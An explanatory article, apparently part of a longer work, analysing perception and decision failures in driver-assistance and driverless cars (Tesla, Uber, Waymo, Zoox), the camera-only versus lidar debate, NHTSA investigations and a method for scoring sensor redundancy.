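On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit the side of a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, at 74 miles per hour, killing the car's driver. The truck was turning left across the car's lanes, and Tesla's Autopilot was controlling the car's steering and speed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), each driver had up to 10.4 seconds to notice the other vehicle. The car's data contain no sign that its software detected the truck.

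The car had a camera and a radar. Tesla said at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky, which would mean the camera image had too little contrast. The images investigators recovered from the car did not show the crash, so they cannot confirm this.

NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing traffic. Its emergency braking was designed to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. Under the definitions in ISO 21448, omitting crossing traffic made the specification insufficient, regardless of what the camera recorded. The omission was normal at the time. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, and none had designed its emergency braking to respond to crossing vehicles. The agency's investigation covered 43,781 Teslas, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control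 systems* (2017), and ended in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

The way the car combined its sensors was also risky. If the camera detected something in the car's path but the software could not classify it as a vehicle, the car would brake only if the radar detected it too. The same rule made the office robot miss eight times as many obstacles as it did with its lidar alone. NTSB describes the rule but does not say whether it contributed to the crash.

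NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, together with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. Tesla told owners in the manual to use automatic steering only on limited-access roads, but the car let the driver use it on a road with crossing traffic. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and during that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

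### Tempe: a pedestrian detected and reclassified

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. NTSB reconstructed what the software did as the pedestrian pushed a bicycle across the road in the dark:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
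|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between not moving and driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
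| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each new classification erased the record of past movement, so the software could not determine that the object was crossing the road. It never classified the pedestrian as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally encountering people who crossed that way.

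Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 miles per hour, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds before braking had to start. But 2.1 seconds before impact, the software predicted a bicycle riding along the next lane, which did not require the car to brake.

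When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in to avoid reacting to false alarms. By then the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact. It sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The human operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a crash is unavoidable.

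The car also had a separate emergency braking system from its manufacturer, Volvo, that might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies expected their radars to interfere because they used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

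### Chains, gates and smoke

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 driverless taxis, which carry cameras, lidar and radar, because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the software responded. This wording doesn't make clear whether the cars failed to detect the barriers or detected them and responded badly, and the cause may differ between collisions.

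A thin chain can hang between two lidar beams, as calculated earlier, but nothing in the filing shows that this happened, and it would be a poor explanation for collisions with most gates. Waymo says that new software, installed across the fleet between 7 November and 26 December 2024, significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The update may have improved detection, in which case the existing sensors must already have been capturing some of the barriers, or it may have improved the response instead. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and Waymo does not say whether that car had the new software.

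On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* gives the location as Las Vegas. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Firefighters had not yet placed cones. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar event in its records.

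Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers all 105 vehicles running the software. The company describes the defect as software that may not "detect and respond to heavy smoke". The vehicles carry thermal and ordinary cameras, lidar and radar. Thermal cameras can often detect a person through smoke, but the vehicle must also recognise that it should stay out of a fire scene. Zoox has not said what each sensor recorded on the day. It released an update on 15 July to improve its vehicles' existing smoke detection.

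The recall came about a week after the top US car safety official warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

An earlier Zoox recall involved losing an object after detecting it, as in Tempe. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a risk that a vehicle at low speed loses track of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user right next to it. Zoox considered this highly unlikely while the vehicle was moving.

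### When the car may have detected the problem

Some recalls that appear to be about perception failures are at least partly about the car's decisions. In the clearest case, on 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi entered a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses with flashing red lights, but set off again too early.

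The closed-lane recalls are less clearly the result of perception failures. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, did not recognise the construction zone, or did both. A car that drives between cones to avoid what its software ranks as a greater hazard may have detected every cone. To recognise a construction zone, the software must also infer from a row of cones that the whole lane is closed.

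Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem came back. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November the only remedy was to stay off freeways.

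The table sorts the cases by where the failure occurred and adds a judgement about whether a different sensor would have helped.

| Case | Where the failure occurred | Could another type of sensor have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston | Specification, with no detection recorded | Only if Tesla had also designed the system for crossing traffic |
| Uber, Tempe | Classification, tracking and the decision to delay braking | Probably not, since radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian in time |
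| Waymo, chains and gates | Detection or response | Unknown |
| Zoox, smoke | Detection of smoke, response to it, or both | Unknown |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Recognition of the zone, priorities, or both | Unlikely where priorities were at fault |
| Waymo, flooded road | Decision | No |
| Waymo, school buses | Decision to set off again | Unlikely |

Six of the seven cases involved vehicles with cameras, lidar and radar. This is not evidence against lidar, because recall reports do not list the crashes that a sensor prevented.

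### The case for cameras alone, and the replies

Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, uses only cameras to perceive the road. The company stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America in 2021. Waymo and Zoox combine cameras with lidar and radar. Mobileye keeps its cameras in one channel and its radar and lidar in another.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make a car less safe because the software cannot determine which sensor is right when they disagree with the cameras. The best evidence for this concerns older car radars, which measure height poorly. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, showed a radar losing and regaining track of a car braking hard ahead, and a Tesla slowing down for a bridge because of its radar. The Tempe crash also gives the argument some support, since Uber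 delayed braking because it feared false alarms, and switched off Volvo's system partly because it expected radar interference.

Developers who combine sensors reply that removing one ends the disagreement but leaves the camera's errors uncorrected. Without its ultrasonic sensors, the office robot would not detect the glass wall, which its lidar misses, and would drive into it. Complaints about false braking also continued after Tesla dropped radar. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after receiving 354 complaints about unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. The complaints do not establish a cause, but they make it harder to argue that radar was mainly responsible for the false braking.

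Musk also said that conflicting sensors kept Waymo's cars from driving on highways. Waymo opened freeway trips to the public three months later and withdrew them in November 2026. Its July filing does not mention disagreement between sensors, although the withdrawal might seem to prove Musk right.

Tesla's second argument is cost. A top lidar once cost around $75,000, and Karpathy pointed out in 2022 that each extra type of sensor also needs suppliers, calibration, software and staff. The purchase price is now a much weaker objection. Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer, announced a car lidar for 2025 at under $200, though a robotaxi needs several lidars and some must be more capable than that model. Waymo has also cut its sensor count, from 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars in its fifth-generation system to 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars in its sixth. Karpathy's point about the other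 costs still holds, and it probably matters more to a company selling millions of private cars than to one running a few thousand taxis that earn fares all day.

The third argument is that people drive by sight, on roads designed for human eyes, so cameras with good enough software should be able to do the same. The Tempe crash gives evidence for both sides. In the recordings from the car's forward cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, while the radar and lidar detected something more than five seconds before. But when police recreated the scene, an officer at the wheel could see a person in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres), much further than the 107 metres at which the radar first detected something. The officer was driving at 5 miles per hour and knew what to look for, so this is probably close to the limit of human sight there. Human sight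 was good enough at that spot, but the video from those 2018 cameras was a poor substitute for it, though newer cameras are better in the dark.

Human sight is also a low standard for driverless cars, because people crash in fog and low sun, and developers promise that the cars will do better. A camera-only car can slow down in fog as a careful driver does, but only if it detects that its view is poor.

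Tesla's fourth argument is that millions of customers' cars can send back examples of rare situations. Karpathy described a training set of a million short videos from the fleet. Suppose a car meets a chain across the road once in a million miles. A million private cars driving 30 miles a day would meet 30 chains a day, while Waymo's 4,488 taxis, at 200 miles a day each, would meet about one. This is an advantage for objects that cameras record but software fails to recognise. More examples help much less when glare has washed out the image, because there is little left to recognise. Developers who use lidar get an accurate distance with each training image, so each of their examples may teach the software more.

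On this evidence, each side's strongest point concerns a different type of failure. A developer could want both large amounts of data, which help with unfamiliar objects in clear view, and a different sensor, which helps when the camera receives too little usable light.

### Two NHTSA investigations

NHTSA opened an investigation of Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. It is examining whether the software can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. An engineering analysis studies a possible defect more closely before NHTSA decides whether to seek a recall. The upgrade is not a finding that the cars are defective or that they crashed because they had no lidar or radar.

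Lidar works better than a camera in low sun, and radar works better in fog and dust, so other sensors could help in some of these conditions. But an investigator would still have to find out for each crash what the cameras recorded, what the software did with it, and whether the driver had time to take over. A warning that the cameras' view had deteriorated might also have prevented some of the crashes without any new sensor.

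In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of comma.ai, whose device adds driver assistance to existing cars. The device relies mainly on its own cameras, but in some car models the software also uses the factory-fitted radar. Any defect the agency finds could be in the driver monitoring, the steering or the connection to a particular car, so the investigation alone does not show whether cameras are enough.

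### What crash rates can show

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. If the figure is right, it is strong evidence for the safety of the service as a whole. It does not show how much of the improvement comes from lidar, because Waymo also uses detailed maps, remote staff and professional maintenance, and can keep its cars off the road when flooding is likely.

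Comparing Waymo with Tesla is harder still, because most Teslas using Full Self-Driving have a person at the wheel who is supposed to correct mistakes. Suppose a supervised system makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its drivers catch 99% of these errors. It would crash once per million miles. A driverless system that makes 50 times fewer errors, or one every 500,000 miles, would crash twice per million miles because nobody is there to catch them.

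Fleets also differ in their roads, speeds, weather and hours of operation, and companies count different events as crashes. One may count only crashes that set off an airbag, while another counts every contact. Serious-crash rates can also miss perception failures. Waymo's 16 collisions with chains and gates injured nobody, so an injury count would omit them, although a chain at neck height could kill a cyclist the same software was meant to protect.

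To isolate the effect of a sensor, developers would need to change the sensor and keep everything else the same. Tesla came fairly close when it removed radar from otherwise similar cars, but it also changed the software. A better test would use recordings from cars with cameras, radar and lidar. Developers could train one version of the software on all the data and another on the camera images alone, with equal effort, and count the obstacles each version missed in new recordings. Withholding lidar data from software already trained with it would underestimate how well cameras can work alone, because the software would have learned to rely on the lidar.

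### Counting conditions instead of sensors

Such a test would be most useful if developers reported the results separately for each condition. Ferreira and Fallahi (November 2026) judge redundancy this way in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, asking which abilities a car keeps in each condition and after each type of failure. They treat the number of sensors as secondary. They compare costs only among designs that already meet the safety requirements, so a saving can never make up for a missing ability.

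Each sensor gets a score from 0 to 1 for each ability, reduced for conditions such as rain or fog. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the reduced scores, the combined score is

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

For detecting objects, a camera scores 0.75, a lidar 0.90 and a radar 0.75. Fog multiplies these by 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90. Applying the formula to a few sets of sensors in fog gives:

| Sensors | Combined score in fog |
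|---|---|
| One camera | 0.34 |
| Two cameras | 0.56 |
| One camera and one radar | 0.78 |
| One camera, one lidar and one radar | 0.90 |
| Six cameras | 0.92 |

The formula can mislead, as the last row shows. It rates six side-by-side cameras above the mixed set, although in thick fog they all lose the same object and the sixth adds almost nothing. Ferreira and Fallahi warn that the score is not a probability and that developers must model shared causes separately. Those shared causes are the main issue in the camera-only dispute.

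The method was tried on an invented driverless car with 18 components, eight of them sensors. The car had enough of each ability overall, but it failed a second check of each direction separately. The largest shortfall, which counting the sensors would not reveal, was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radars had failed.

The result also depended on what the car had to do after a failure. The design failed if the car had to keep driving after losing its cameras, lidars or radars, but passed if the rules allowed a safe stop instead. Even then, the designers could remove only the rear camera without other changes, and only under some of those rules. Moving sensors or merging their functions gave more options, the best of which cut lifetime costs by 5.55%.

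As Ferreira and Fallahi acknowledge, all these numbers come from invented inputs, so they cannot be used to determine how many sensors a real car needs. Ferreira and Fallahi also do not test a camera-only design. To apply their method to one, a developer would have to replace the invented fog score with measurements from real fog and decide whether the car may pull over when the fog gets too thick.
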